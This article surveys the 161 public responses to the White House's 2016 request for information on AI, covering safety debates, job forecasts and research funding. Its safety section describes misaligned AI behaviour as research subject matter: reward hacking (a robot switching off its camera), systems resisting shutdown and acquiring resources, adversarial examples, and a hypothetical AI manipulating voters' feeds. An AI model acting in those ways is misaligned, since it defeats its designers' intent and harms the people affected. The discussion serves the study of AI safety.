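# Public responses to the 2016 White House request for information on artificial intelligence

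## What the White House asked and who answered

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public how the United States should prepare for artificial intelligence (AI). It received 161 responses, some only a line long, and published them together on 6 September. The respondents included students, a self-described truck driver, Google, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Five weeks later the Obama administration issued a policy report on AI and a plan for federal research.

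Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on policy and budget questions that involve science and technology. Its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which federal agencies coordinate their work in those fields. The NSTC's 2016 policy report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the October report), contains an official account of how the consultation ran.

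OSTP used a request for information (RFI), a published government notice that invites anyone to answer set questions. The replies come only from those who learn of the notice and choose to respond, so they are not a representative sample of the public, and the agency has no duty to follow them.

### How the consultation came about

On 3 May 2016, Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, announced four public workshops on AI. His text appears in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016). Felten wrote that recent breakthroughs had brought money and momentum to the field, though AI remained "confined to narrow, specific tasks". He expected it to help doctors diagnose patients and teachers tailor lessons to each student. He named jobs, safety and regulation among the difficult policy questions. The workshops would feed into a public report later that year.

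The same announcement introduced a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members were to follow advances in AI in government, in industry and abroad, and to encourage agencies to use AI in their services, for instance through pilot projects. Twenty departments and agencies joined, from the Department of Defense to the Social Security Administration. Felten and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology chaired the subcommittee, and Terah Lyons, an OSTP policy adviser, was its executive secretary. Lyons was also the named contact for the RFI, and she and Felten later released the responses. The officials who ran the consultation thus had leading roles in the subcommittee that wrote the October report.

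That report lists five workshops:

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
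| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The extra workshop is the Palo Alto session, which was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. Officials seem to have added it to the series afterwards. On 28 June, five days after the session, *White House OSTP Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (Wright, 2016) still called that day's Pittsburgh workshop the third and the upcoming New York one the "fourth and final", but by September OSTP was counting five.

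More than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The co-hosts also held separate meetings or conference sessions alongside each workshop, which government staff attended. The 161 written responses were therefore a modest part of what officials heard.

### The notice of 27 June

OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices, on 27 June. OSTP wrote there that it wanted a view of AI "across all sectors" in order to recommend directions for research and identify challenges and opportunities. It listed eleven topics. Four repeated the workshop themes:

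- the legal and governance implications of AI
- its use for the public good
- safety and control
- its social and economic implications

Six more topics dealt mainly with how to advance the field. OSTP asked for the most pressing fundamental questions in AI research and the research gaps that most needed filling to benefit the public. It asked what training people would need, and how universities could keep their teaching staff while student numbers rose sharply. It also asked how government, universities and philanthropies could encourage research across disciplines, which data sets would speed up development, and whether "market shaping" would help. Market shaping covers incentive prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that nobody yet makes. The eleventh topic was anything else respondents thought OSTP should consider.

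Some respondents objected to the questions. The philosopher Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University called the absence of research ethics from the announcement "a significant blind spot" (Respondent 50, or R50, in OSTP's 2016 compilation, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). A libertarian respondent (R38) argued that there is no such thing as the "public good", while a sympathetic one (R68) asked OSTP to define the phrase.

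People could reply by web form, fax or post, and OSTP had to receive their answers by 22 July, 25 days after publication. It would not consider responses over 2,000 words. Respondents could skip topics but had to give the number of each one they addressed. OSTP warned that it might post responses online "without change", and asked people to leave out trade secrets and personal details. It would not pay people for preparing their responses or for the use of them. The only outcome OSTP mentioned was a public report that the workshops and the subcommittee's efforts "may feed into", and it did not say that the responses might do so too.

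The web form listed nine topics, while the Federal Register listed eleven. R69 gives both numbers for the topic "additional information", 11 in the Federal Register and 9 on the White House site. R49, which follows the web list, shows that the form omitted the topics on data sets and market shaping. "Topic 9" therefore means training data in R72 and general remarks in R77. A tally of answers by topic number would mix the two, and thin coverage of data sets or prizes may only mean that many people never saw those questions.

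### The 161 entries

The compilation is dated 1 September 2016. Felten and Lyons (2016) released it five days later as a PDF and a machine-readable file. They described the respondents as "individuals, academics and researchers, non-profit organizations, and industry" but gave no numbers for each group. The entries are unsorted, and each appears under the name and affiliation the respondent supplied. OSTP replaced e-mail addresses and other contact details with rows of X's, but typing errors remain, which suggests that it did little other editing.

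The entries appear to be in order of arrival. R35 is dated 4 July, and R74 was written on 20 July. If that pattern holds to the end, more than half of the entries arrived in the last three days. The first 79 entries take up about a quarter of the text and the other 82 take up the rest, so the later entries are on average about three times as long.

By stated affiliation, the first 79 entries divide roughly as follows: 27 from private individuals, including people using joke names, 26 naming a company, 18 from universities and similar institutions, three from non-profits, three from government staff, and two from a professional body, the American College of Radiology. The mix for all 161 probably leans further towards organisations, because the institutional papers tended to come at the deadline.

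A company's name on an entry is weak evidence of the company's position. Many of the 26 come from very small firms or from a single employee. In R26, an employee of the defence contractor Leidos stated that the views were personal, as did a Harvard radiologist in R45. An Oracle manager (R66) wrote only "full speed ahead" and offered to help. In R57, someone at the chip maker NVIDIA asked only where to submit documents and whether there was a contact person, but a count by affiliation would still record the entry as a response from NVIDIA.

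The private entries vary just as much. R10 only welcomes "our new arificial overlords". R8 consists of the advice "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably a slip for Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that forbid a robot to harm people. R78, submitted under the name "Master Yoda" of the "Jedi Order", is a link to a paper on AI and political organisation in the novels of Iain M. Banks. Other private entries run to several pages, including R49, which works through all nine topics on the web form from a set of stated principles.

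Several institutions submitted formal papers. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent an essay (R64) calling for a large public programme on the science of intelligence. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington digital-rights group, is dated the day of the deadline. *Comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (Castro and New, 2016), filed for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology-policy think tank, has the same date. *The Future of AI* (Wright, 2016) reported that the Computing Community Consortium, which had co-hosted the Washington workshop, also responded. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) links to what MIRI calls its "primary submission". Organisations like these had staff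 whose job was to write such papers, and several already knew the officials' agenda from the workshops.

The 161 entries contain fewer than 161 separate views. A student submitted the same text twice, as R12 and R13, and so did a radiologist, as R53 and R54. One person sent R5, R6 and R7 as three numbered parts, and another split two subjects between R42 and R43. In R74, a small-scale AI programmer who had just heard of the RFI asked for two more weeks, and in R75 the same person supplied an e-mail address. Counting each person once, the first 79 entries come from 73 respondents. A few of those respondents offered no opinion. R25, for example, is a link to a video about social robots.

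The larger problem is that respondents were self-selected. University staff make up a very small part of the American population, yet they wrote 18 of the first 79 entries. OSTP had asked for the views of "the American people", but entries also came from Budapest, Sydney and Prague. Henry Claypool, of a disability-policy centre at the University of California, San Francisco, argued in R60 that people with disabilities and chronic conditions stood to gain most from AI and were the least likely to be heard in the debate.

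The share of entries expressing a view therefore cannot measure public opinion, and gathering more responses in the same way would not have fixed this. The compilation is better evidence of which arguments people were making in 2016 and who was making them. Even claims about "most respondents" need care, because people could skip topics. Someone who wrote only about medical imaging did not take a side on regulation, which matters when interpreting the October report's reference to a "general consensus" on regulation among commenters.

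### Four terms

OSTP did not define AI in the notice, and respondents used the term for very different things. In R26, AI could be as simple as a software-driven thermostat, while R16 was about a future being that would deserve to be called "whom".

*Narrow AI* was the usual term in 2016 for systems built for one kind of task, such as translating text, recognising images or playing Go. The AI products then on the market were narrow. According to the NSTC, each application seemed to need its own methods, so success at one task did not carry over to the next.

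*General AI*, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. It was hypothetical in 2016, and respondents disagreed about whether it deserved attention. GoodAI, a Prague company (R77), said its mission was to build general AI "as fast as possible", while R59 urged OSTP to leave the subject aside for the time being and concentrate on people who misuse existing tools.

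*Superintelligence* means a system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route people discussed was a feedback loop in which a sufficiently able system designs a better one, which designs a better one again, until machines far surpass human abilities. The NSTC described this "intelligence explosion" in the October report and added that it was far from certain that it was likely, or even possible.

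*Value alignment* means making a system pursue what its users or society want, not merely its stated objective. In machine learning, a developer writes an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and training adjusts the system's internal settings to make that score as high as possible. The objective can differ from what people want because training ignores anything the formula leaves out. For instance, a hospital scheduling system scored only on average waiting time could do well by always putting the longest and most complicated cases last.

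## What respondents said about safety and control

Safety and control was the third topic in the RFI, and respondents who addressed it had very different dangers in mind. Some were concerned about a future machine more capable than its makers, and others about a faulty drone, a biased hiring program, or a public too frightened to support sensible policy. The longer papers in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's compilation take four broad positions, although some organisations held more than one.

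### Alignment research before anyone needs it

In R136, Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, worried that advanced systems would "pursue their programmed goals all too well" when those goals did not match what people intended. He argued that the danger had little to do with machines waking up and rebelling.

Soares took the core of his argument from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the leading undergraduate textbook on AI. The first premise is that the objective function may not capture human values, which are very hard to define. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

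Russell added that when an objective depends on only *k* of a situation's *n* variables, the best-scoring solution will often push the remaining *n* − *k* variables to extreme values. For example, if a driverless car's objective counts only travel time, and harder braking and acceleration save even a second, the highest-scoring drive wastes fuel, wears out the tyres and throws the passengers about. Seat colour, however, has no effect on travel time, so optimising for time gives no reason to change it. The argument therefore depends on how many of the things people care about compete with the stated goal, and a system with wide powers can affect more of them.

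Soares compared this with principal-agent problems, such as when a company's owners design incentives for its managers and get whatever behaviour the incentives reward. He wanted specialists in machine learning, program verification and the mathematics of idealised agents to work together on strong guarantees about how advanced systems would behave.

Andrew Critch, a research fellow at MIRI, sent his own response, R84. He thought value alignment was far more important in the long run than self-driving car accidents. He argued for starting work on it in 2016 because building a new field of research is slow, and expert surveys gave median dates between 2040 and 2050 for when superhuman AI would be possible.

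Critch also wanted to change how AI researchers are trained. Security engineers spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems because they expect intelligent adversaries to look for loopholes. He called this habit a "security mindset" and thought machine-learning researchers had too little of it. Their field had advanced quickly through trial and error. Critch considered that method unsafe for a superintelligent machine and wanted a theory that could predict its behaviour before anyone ran it, even as a test.

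He argued that some problems would not show up in near-term systems. For example, two AI systems might cooperate with or threaten each other without exchanging a message if each could simulate the other or prove theorems about it, which the agents that game theorists study cannot do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought these worries to a wide audience, replied for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In R97 he recommended four "shovel ready" research topics:

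- scalable oversight, or getting a system to behave as intended when human feedback is rare or absent
- interruptibility, or removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it
- reward hacking, or preventing a system from scoring well in a destructive way by taking its objective very literally
- value learning, or inferring what people want without asking them, even though people are not perfectly rational

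The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also works on risks from advanced AI, sent two responses. In R149, which MIRI excerpted, Anthony Aguirre argued that writing down human values would probably fail because people rely on shared, unspoken knowledge when they discuss what they want. A formal version leaves things out, and nobody can reliably list what they have forgotten. He also said that profitable AI attracts money for more AI research, but not necessarily for work on safety and ethics that lies outside companies' interests. In R95, his colleague Richard Mallah proposed, without explaining how he chose the figure, that at least 5% of AI funding should go to robustness, value alignment, safety and interpretability (making a system's workings understandable to people).

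OpenAI, then a non-profit less than a year old, wanted public funding for alignment "early rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur", but most of its safety answer in R90 concerned existing systems. Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues described adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a machine-learning system. An altered photo of a stop sign could look unchanged to a person while the system classified it as a yield sign. The attacker does not need access to the target, because an image that fools one model often fools others. OpenAI asked the government to find out, for instance, whether altered street signs could mislead military self-driving vehicles.

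### Safety as an engineering problem

Google thought many discussions of machine learning dwelt on the distant future and on "theoretical edge cases". In R145 it called for "rigorous engineering research" that would give developers tools for tangible problems, and it offered a recent paper as a model. X, the laboratory that ran self-driving car and delivery drone projects for Google's parent company, endorsed the same paper in R104. (X sent a nearly identical response again as R106.)

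The paper had come out in June, about a month before the deadline. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, dealt with accidents, cases where a designer has a certain objective in mind but the system produces harmful and unexpected results. They described five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

| Problem | What goes wrong | The robot's version |
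|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores everything except the task | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker |
| Reward hacking | The system finds an unintended way to score well | It disables its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check the results often enough | It throws out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | Trying things out causes damage | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
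| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses its office routine on a factory floor |

In the first two problems, the designer has written the wrong objective. In the third, the designer has a way of judging results, but using it often would take too many resources. In the last two, the objective is right, but the system does harm while learning or learns from inadequate data.

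Reward hacking is the easiest to follow in detail. With some invented numbers, the robot example works like this:

1. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot has no direct measure of cleanliness. It has only a camera.
2. The designer therefore bases the score on what the camera picks up, and deducts one point for every mess in view.
3. With ten messes in view, the score is −10. Cleaning one raises it to −9, and cleaning all ten raises it to 0, the maximum.
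4. Switching off the camera also raises the score to 0, immediately and with almost no effort.
5. Training reinforces whatever scores best. Once the robot has found the switch it has no reason to stop using it, and the office stays dirty.

The obvious fixes create new loopholes. If the designer rewards each mess cleaned, the robot can make messes in order to clean them. If the designer notices that cleaner offices use more bleach and rewards bleach use instead, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Capping the reward does not help either, because a robot with its camera off can stay below the cap.

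Amodei and colleagues thought a full solution would be very difficult, but they suggested several partial defences. One is a second system that looks for cases where the first earns a high score that a human would call undeserved. Another is a "trip wire", a loophole that developers deliberately leave open and monitor to detect when a system exploits it.

The robot example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" doesn't require consciousness or superhuman intelligence, so it suited Google's preference for tangible problems. The paper also suited people worried about superintelligence. Critch, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute all cited it, and two of Bostrom's four topics are on its list. The support from Google and X is less significant than it looks, since three of the paper's six authors worked at Google.

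The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international society with over 3,000 members, reached a similar position without citing the paper. In R105, it proposed a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" that would draw on other branches of engineering. It argued that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. AAAI worried mainly about speed and scale, because AI can make decisions faster and more widely than people can monitor them. High-speed trading had already produced an "arms race" of this kind. AAAI thought the government should consider whether some settings needed limits so that people could keep control.

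In Boeing's response (R94), Manuel Beltran recalled that an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a military helicopter drone, "went rogue" over Washington in 2010. He argued that a separate control system, independent of the drone's communications, would have contained the problem. Boeing was investigating a device that would monitor an aircraft's autonomous system and start a fail-safe procedure if the system behaved unexpectedly. Beltran wrote that testers could estimate how a system that learns would probably behave, but could never prove that it would do nothing wrong.

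Boeing's response was also less optimistic than most from industry. Beltran considered the benefits of narrow AI self-evident, but wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He also worried that memory implants could give their owners an intellectual advantage that other people could not afford, and that software copies of human brains could let the richest and most powerful multiply their influence.

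### Objections to talk of superintelligence

Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce traced fears of rogue AI to the idea that machines could become sentient. "AI operates within the parameters that humans permit," he wrote in R103, and he concluded that the real dangers were human error and malice. This does not answer MIRI's argument, because Soares had said that consciousness was not the issue, and a cleaning robot that switches off its camera is still operating within its parameters.

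Two academics, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, made a more careful version of Day's point in R87. They thought the word "autonomy" misled the public, because programming and hardware limit what any robot can do. A Roomba vacuum cleaner will not fly or climb the walls, even if its owner cannot predict its path across the floor. Such limits are less reassuring for a system that controls a power station or has access to the internet, because the actions it is permitted to take already include harmful ones.

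Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, was more concerned that officials who speculated about catastrophe would invite reckless rules and delay real benefits, such as better medical diagnosis. "Fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs," he wrote in R111. His argument is weakest where he treats a risk that nobody can measure as one that policymakers can set aside, since he said only that it was unclear whether a runaway AI was possible.

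Hagemann feared broad regulation, and MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute also opposed it at that stage, though they were among the organisations most worried about superintelligence. Critch warned against alarming the public, arguing that scientists who feel attacked become defensive and may dismiss the problem.

The professional societies were mainly worried that people misunderstand AI. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM SIGAI) wrote in R119 that superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized". It considered exaggerated optimism as harmful as exaggerated pessimism, because people who overrate AI may use it carelessly, then become disappointed and turn against AI research. AAAI thought that successes such as AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, had given people a false impression of general intelligence.

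AAAI added that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had presented it, but it cited no survey. Bostrom cited a survey he had co-written, in which most of the experts expected AI to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person before 2050. Both claims could be true, since a researcher might expect human-level machines but doubt that they would soon become far more capable. Bostrom also named prominent AI researchers who shared his concerns, including two founders of DeepMind. DeepMind's response, R98, discusses privacy, bias and autonomous weapons but does not mention superintelligence.

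### The harms already present

Shannon Vallor, who had criticised the notice for leaving out research ethics, also regarded superintelligence as a distraction. Unlike Day and Hagemann, she thought it distracted people from other serious dangers, and she argued in R50 that "highly speculative fears" too often hid ethical problems that needed immediate action.

Respondents discussed human oversight of systems that affect life and death, such as driverless cars, diagnostic software and lethal robots. They also discussed hidden bias in algorithms and training data, which could lead to unjust decisions in policing, lending, housing and employment. A third topic was automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine far more than its abilities justify, which can undermine human oversight. For example, a hospital may require a doctor to approve every diagnosis, but the rule doesn't protect patients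 if the doctor approves whatever the software suggests. Better objective functions alone would not solve this, because part of the problem is how people use the system.

Vallor's list went beyond accidents. She expected people to lose intellectual and moral skills as machines took over more complex tasks, and to form emotional attachments that companies could exploit. She wanted grants for research on AI ethics and on how ethicists and AI researchers could work together. She overstated her case by saying "real AI researchers" already knew these were the priorities, since Russell, a leading AI researcher, took the long-term problem seriously.

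### What the disagreements turned on

The two sides disagreed less about timing than their tone suggests. ACM SIGAI thought superintelligence was decades away, and so did many of the people worried about it. Critch's surveys pointed to the 2040s, and Bostrom accepted that dangerous systems might not exist for decades. The two sides disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Critch thought the research might take all of that time, while Hagemann wanted the government to wait until the prospect of harm became realistic.

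A second disagreement was about method. Amodei and colleagues chose problems that researchers could already test experimentally, and thought extreme scenarios encouraged imprecise speculation. Critch welcomed their work but also wanted theoretical research, because he expected some problems to appear only in much more capable systems, where a mistake could be permanent. Which approach is better depends on whether failures in current systems resemble those of future ones. Nobody could settle that in 2016, which was a good reason to fund both kinds of research.

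It is harder to judge whether long-term worries crowded out concern about present harms. Vallor's complaint was about attention, and she gave no figures for attention or funding. The two concerns can also overlap. In R92, Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan imagined a social media company in 2032 that sets an AI system to maximise profit. The system finds that profits are 0.6% higher when one party holds the presidency, so it changes which friends' posts people see in five swing states. The cause is a badly chosen objective, as in MIRI's argument, and the result is the kind of manipulation that Vallor feared.

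Almost all of these respondents supported more research on safety. MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, AAAI and ACM SIGAI all asked for it. The Chamber of Commerce wanted the government to support basic research into safety and bias. Hagemann approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute's case for safety research, but did not request funding himself. Despite its doubts about superintelligence, AAAI listed aligning AI with the values of users and society among the important research gaps.

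This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because several of the organisations could have expected to receive some of the money. The organisations also meant different things by "safety research", from proofs about idealised agents to tests of traffic-sign recognition.

### The forecasts and research topics ten years later

The forecast of "decades", which the October report also adopted, looks less secure in late 2026 than it did in 2016, though a decade is too short to disprove it. Officials had asked researchers at the workshops what would show that general AI was approaching. According to the October report, in a passage that MIRI reproduced, some researchers said they would look for one system that could handle a wider range of loosely structured tasks, and others for one method that could do the work of several specialised ones. General-purpose models have since made much progress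 towards both. A single model can now translate, write software and prove new theorems, jobs that each needed a separate system in 2016.

The research topics have held up better than the forecast. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real-world cases. It also examined aspects of those cases that existing technical frameworks did not adequately address. Developers still have no reliable way to make a model pursue what they intend, and reward hacking and scalable oversight remain open problems.

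## What respondents said about jobs and research

Respondents made sharply different forecasts about jobs, as they did about superintelligence. In the Office of Science and Technology Policy's compilation, some predicted that AI would put millions of people out of work within a decade. Others expected it to make workers more productive, as earlier machines had, and worried that talk of mass unemployment would hold the technology back. Respondents usually wanted the government to spend more on research, but they differed widely on what research to fund.

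### Predictions of mass unemployment

Respondents often used truck driving as an example. Chris Nicholson of Skymind, an AI software company, wrote in R1 that driverless vehicles would affect 3.5 million American truckers and more than 5 million people in related jobs. He expected the government to do too little, and predicted more drug use, suicide and political instability as a result. A respondent who signed as "Concerned Truck Driver" (R15) wrote that unemployment could not stay below its 2008 crisis level if AI research went ahead.

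OpenAI's forecast in R90 was more extreme. Goodfellow and his colleagues accepted that earlier technologies had created new jobs, such as maintaining cars instead of caring for horses, but predicted that AI would leave most people "permanently unemployable". They did not explain why new kinds of work would not appear this time. Their conclusion follows only if AI can eventually do the new jobs too, which would require something close to general AI, not just self-driving trucks.

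In R61, Chris Niccolls, who ran a website called Niccolls and Dimes, predicted that AI would replace the country's 60 million "knowledge workers", among whom he counted drivers, in only 15 years, and more than 30 million of them in the first five. He extrapolated from two earlier declines. By his account, farming took 150 years to fall from 70% of American jobs in the 1850s to 2% in 2000, and manufacturing took about 50 years to fall to 8% from its peak in 1967. The speed of those declines doesn't determine how quickly AI will replace workers. Niccolls also reported a shortage of 50,000 truck drivers and an average age of 55, which suggests that vacancies and retirements would absorb some of the losses. He still wanted driverless vehicles as soon as possible, because 32,719 Americans had died in road accidents in 2013.

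Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, was more concerned about who would receive the profits. He wrote in R21 that AI could let owners replace labour with capital entirely, so that one company or person received a whole industry's earnings. A milder version could happen without mass unemployment, if displaced workers found other jobs at lower pay.

### Expectations of higher productivity

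FedScoop's news article on the responses, *Experts*, quotes IBM as expecting "new companies, new jobs and entirely new markets". Castro and New, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, called the idea that AI would raise unemployment one of several "alarmist myths" and asked OSTP to help dispel them.

Adams Nager, an analyst at the centre's parent think tank, told FedScoop that sluggish productivity growth was a reason to doubt that automation was happening fast. If machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per worker should have been rising rapidly. This was reasonable evidence that large-scale displacement had not already begun, but much weaker evidence about driverless trucks, which firms could not yet buy.

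Several respondents described jobs that AI would change but not eliminate. Kim Rees of the design firm Periscopic (R47) pointed to a chatbot that contested parking tickets and suggested extending it to do legal research for public defenders, who would then have more time for their clients. Daniel Golden of the medical software company Arterys (R73) wanted software to take over tedious parts of diagnosis while a doctor signed off on each decision. Robert Zhang of the robotics company CloudMinds (R81) proposed that robots help care for the elderly, because there were too few trained carers.

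In all these examples, demand for the work exceeds supply. If software halves the time each case takes, a public defender's office with a backlog can handle twice as many cases with the same staff, but a haulage firm with a fixed number of deliveries would need fewer drivers. Whether AI replaces workers therefore depends partly on how much demand for a service grows when it becomes cheaper, which can't be determined from IBM's optimism or a count of truckers.

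### Whether retraining could keep up

Respondents disagreed mainly about how quickly AI would affect jobs. Andrew Olney of the University of Memphis (R32) thought the effects would be largely the same as those of the past century of automation, with retraining becoming more important. Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute (R95) predicted that jobs would disappear faster than the economy could create new ones, and that workers would not be able to retrain quickly enough for jobs of similar standing and pay. By that standard, low unemployment would not be enough to show that retraining had worked, because a former driver in a much worse job still counts as employed.

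OpenAI argued that the change would be sudden because companies could turn new AI techniques into products within weeks. That is plausible for software, but trucking firms have to buy vehicles. A firm that replaces a tenth of its fleet each year needs ten years to switch, even if every new truck is driverless. Office work doesn't face this delay because employers can put new programs on the computers their staff already use.

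OSTP had asked little about retraining. Its list of topics mentioned faster training for low- and moderate-income workers only as an example of what market shaping might achieve.

### Proposed remedies

Optimists mostly recommended education. IBM wanted the government to work with universities and companies so that more students and professionals could learn to build or use AI. Tuna Oezer of the company System AI (R70) expected AI to create jobs overall but accepted that people in some low-skilled occupations might need government help to move to new ones. He also warned that raising the minimum wage would speed up the automation of those jobs.

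Other respondents wanted to protect people's incomes directly. Nicholson suggested exploring a basic income or Danish "flexicurity". A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work, while flexicurity makes it fairly easy for firms to dismiss staff but gives people who lose their jobs generous benefits and help finding new ones. Nicholson saw both as ways to pay for a period of retraining.

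Three respondents explained how a basic income might be funded:

- Richard Brouse, a retired IBM employee (R40), proposed modest taxes on businesses' gross revenue and on personal income of every kind. The money would go into a separate fund, as with Social Security.
- Tom Flahive of the Flahive Group (R67) would tax AI companies according to how many workers their products displaced. A maker of collision-avoidance systems would pay for the work that car repairers lost.
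- GoodAI (R77), the Prague company, wanted governments to invest in general AI and distribute their share of the wealth if necessary. GoodAI was trying to build general AI, so it might have received some of the investment.

Brouse's tax would fall unevenly. A 1% tax on revenue takes half the profit of a grocer with a 2% margin, but only a thirtieth of the profit of a software company with a 30% margin. The companies that gained most from AI might lose little of their profit. Flahive's tax would require someone to work out how many repair jobs a single product had eliminated, and it would penalise companies for preventing crashes.

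Mallah's proposal was the most practical because it did not depend on an accurate forecast. He wanted the government to create support programmes in advance, at or near zero, and increase them as jobs disappeared. If the optimists were correct, the programmes would cost very little. OpenAI similarly asked for a contingency plan like those for natural disasters and terrorist attacks. Officials would still have to decide which losses were due to AI, or pay out whatever the cause. Nearly nine years later, Manning (2025), in *U.S. AI Action Plan RFI Response*, also recommended flexible policies because the pace, scale and distribution of the effects on jobs remained hard to predict.

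### Employment since 2016

The forecasts about truckers were wrong on timing. Niccolls thought that half or more of about 5 million driving jobs could disappear within five to ten years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in May 2016 to just over 2 million in May 2024. This growth does not show that the jobs are safe, and the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies (JCPES, 2025) still listed transportation and warehousing among the industries most at risk in its response to a later White House request.

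Niccolls's larger forecast, that AI would replace 30 million knowledge workers by 2021, was also wrong. The risk to office work has grown since then. White House economists cited in the October report expected automation to hurt lower-wage jobs most, but general-purpose models can now do parts of well-paid jobs, such as writing software.

Employers could also use AI to cut jobs without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer people. Most of the remedies proposed in 2016 were for workers who had lost a job. Flahive's tax would be even harder to calculate for jobs that never existed, and retraining programmes for laid-off workers would not help a graduate who could not find a first job. A basic income would cover that graduate but would not provide work experience.

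### The case for public research money

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the October report. Respondents who wanted it to spend more argued that companies would not pay for some of the most important work. Michael Richards, who worked for a large software company (R65), thought public money for basic science and long-term projects would balance the short-term research that dominated industry. The Future of Life Institute made a similar argument about safety.

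The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines gave three reasons for the public programme it proposed in R64. First, AI applications were still based on fifty-year-old ideas and needed a better scientific foundation. Second, companies would develop most of their systems privately, whereas public research would give citizens a say in how the technology developed, as it had with genome sequencing. Third, a better understanding of intelligence might help with education and social conflict. The second reason is the strongest argument for public funding, since a company could also pay for basic science but would have less reason to publish it.

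Others wanted new institutions. Rees proposed a civilian version of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to put research into public use. Wilson Engel of West Desert Enterprises (R35) asked for a classified "Manhattan Project" for AI, which would have ruled out the openness that the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines wanted. The Computing Community Consortium aims to turn ambitious, long-range ideas in computing into funded programmes. Wright referred readers to its response for the results of the June workshop, which covered cities, the environment, health and public welfare.

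Gordon Irlam, who runs a charitable foundation, asked for restraint in R69. He tried to estimate when machines that copied the brain might match human abilities:

1. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and IBM's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip used about 5,400 transistors for each artificial neuron. One brain would therefore need about 460 trillion transistors.
2. Manufacturers made about 2.5 × 10²⁰ transistors in 2014, enough for some 540,000 brains.
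3. If scientists had known how to wire them, running one would have cost about $700 an hour.
4. Computing costs were falling tenfold every eight years. After 24 years, in 2040, the price would be about 70 cents an hour.

Irlam concluded that the government should fund brain research without a medical purpose only if the benefits outweighed the risks. His example was a $100 million project to map a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and use the findings to improve machine learning. The calculation shows that hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle for long, but it does not predict when scientists would understand the brain's wiring. Irlam acknowledged that they knew very little about how large groups of neurons connect.

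### Rival claims on the budget

Respondents in medicine asked for funding for applications of AI. Adam Prater of the American College of Radiology (R53) wanted more federal support for AI in healthcare. His institution was already using machine learning to help diagnose disease. Anthony Samir, the Harvard radiologist (R45), suggested that health insurers and public programmes reward organisations for using AI.

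Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Vanderbilt University (R71) opposed choosing research for its expected public benefit. He argued that number theory once seemed useless but later became the basis of cryptography, so the government should fund AI broadly and let researchers choose their questions. Michael Covington of the University of Georgia (R89) agreed that "discoveries can't be made to order". Stephen Levinson of the University of Illinois (R56) asked for a balance between basic science and applications but did not say what share each should get, which gives an official with a fixed budget little guidance.

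Respondents also disagreed about machine learning. David Colleen of SapientX, which made conversational software, complained that AI research was "stuck in the mud" (R28). He thought that since 2001 the government had concentrated on data mining to find terrorists, and that it should move some of the money to studying language. Roger Schank of Socratic Arts (R31) wanted to revive work on knowledge representation, which means storing facts about the world so that a program can reason with them. He thought researchers had largely abandoned it in the mid-1980s.

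Monica Lopez-Gonzalez of La Petite Noiseuse Productions argued in R58 for combining cognitive science with the arts. She believed machines could not become creative until scientists understood human perception, consciousness and creativity, and that a program that learned from millions of examples would only reproduce existing patterns.

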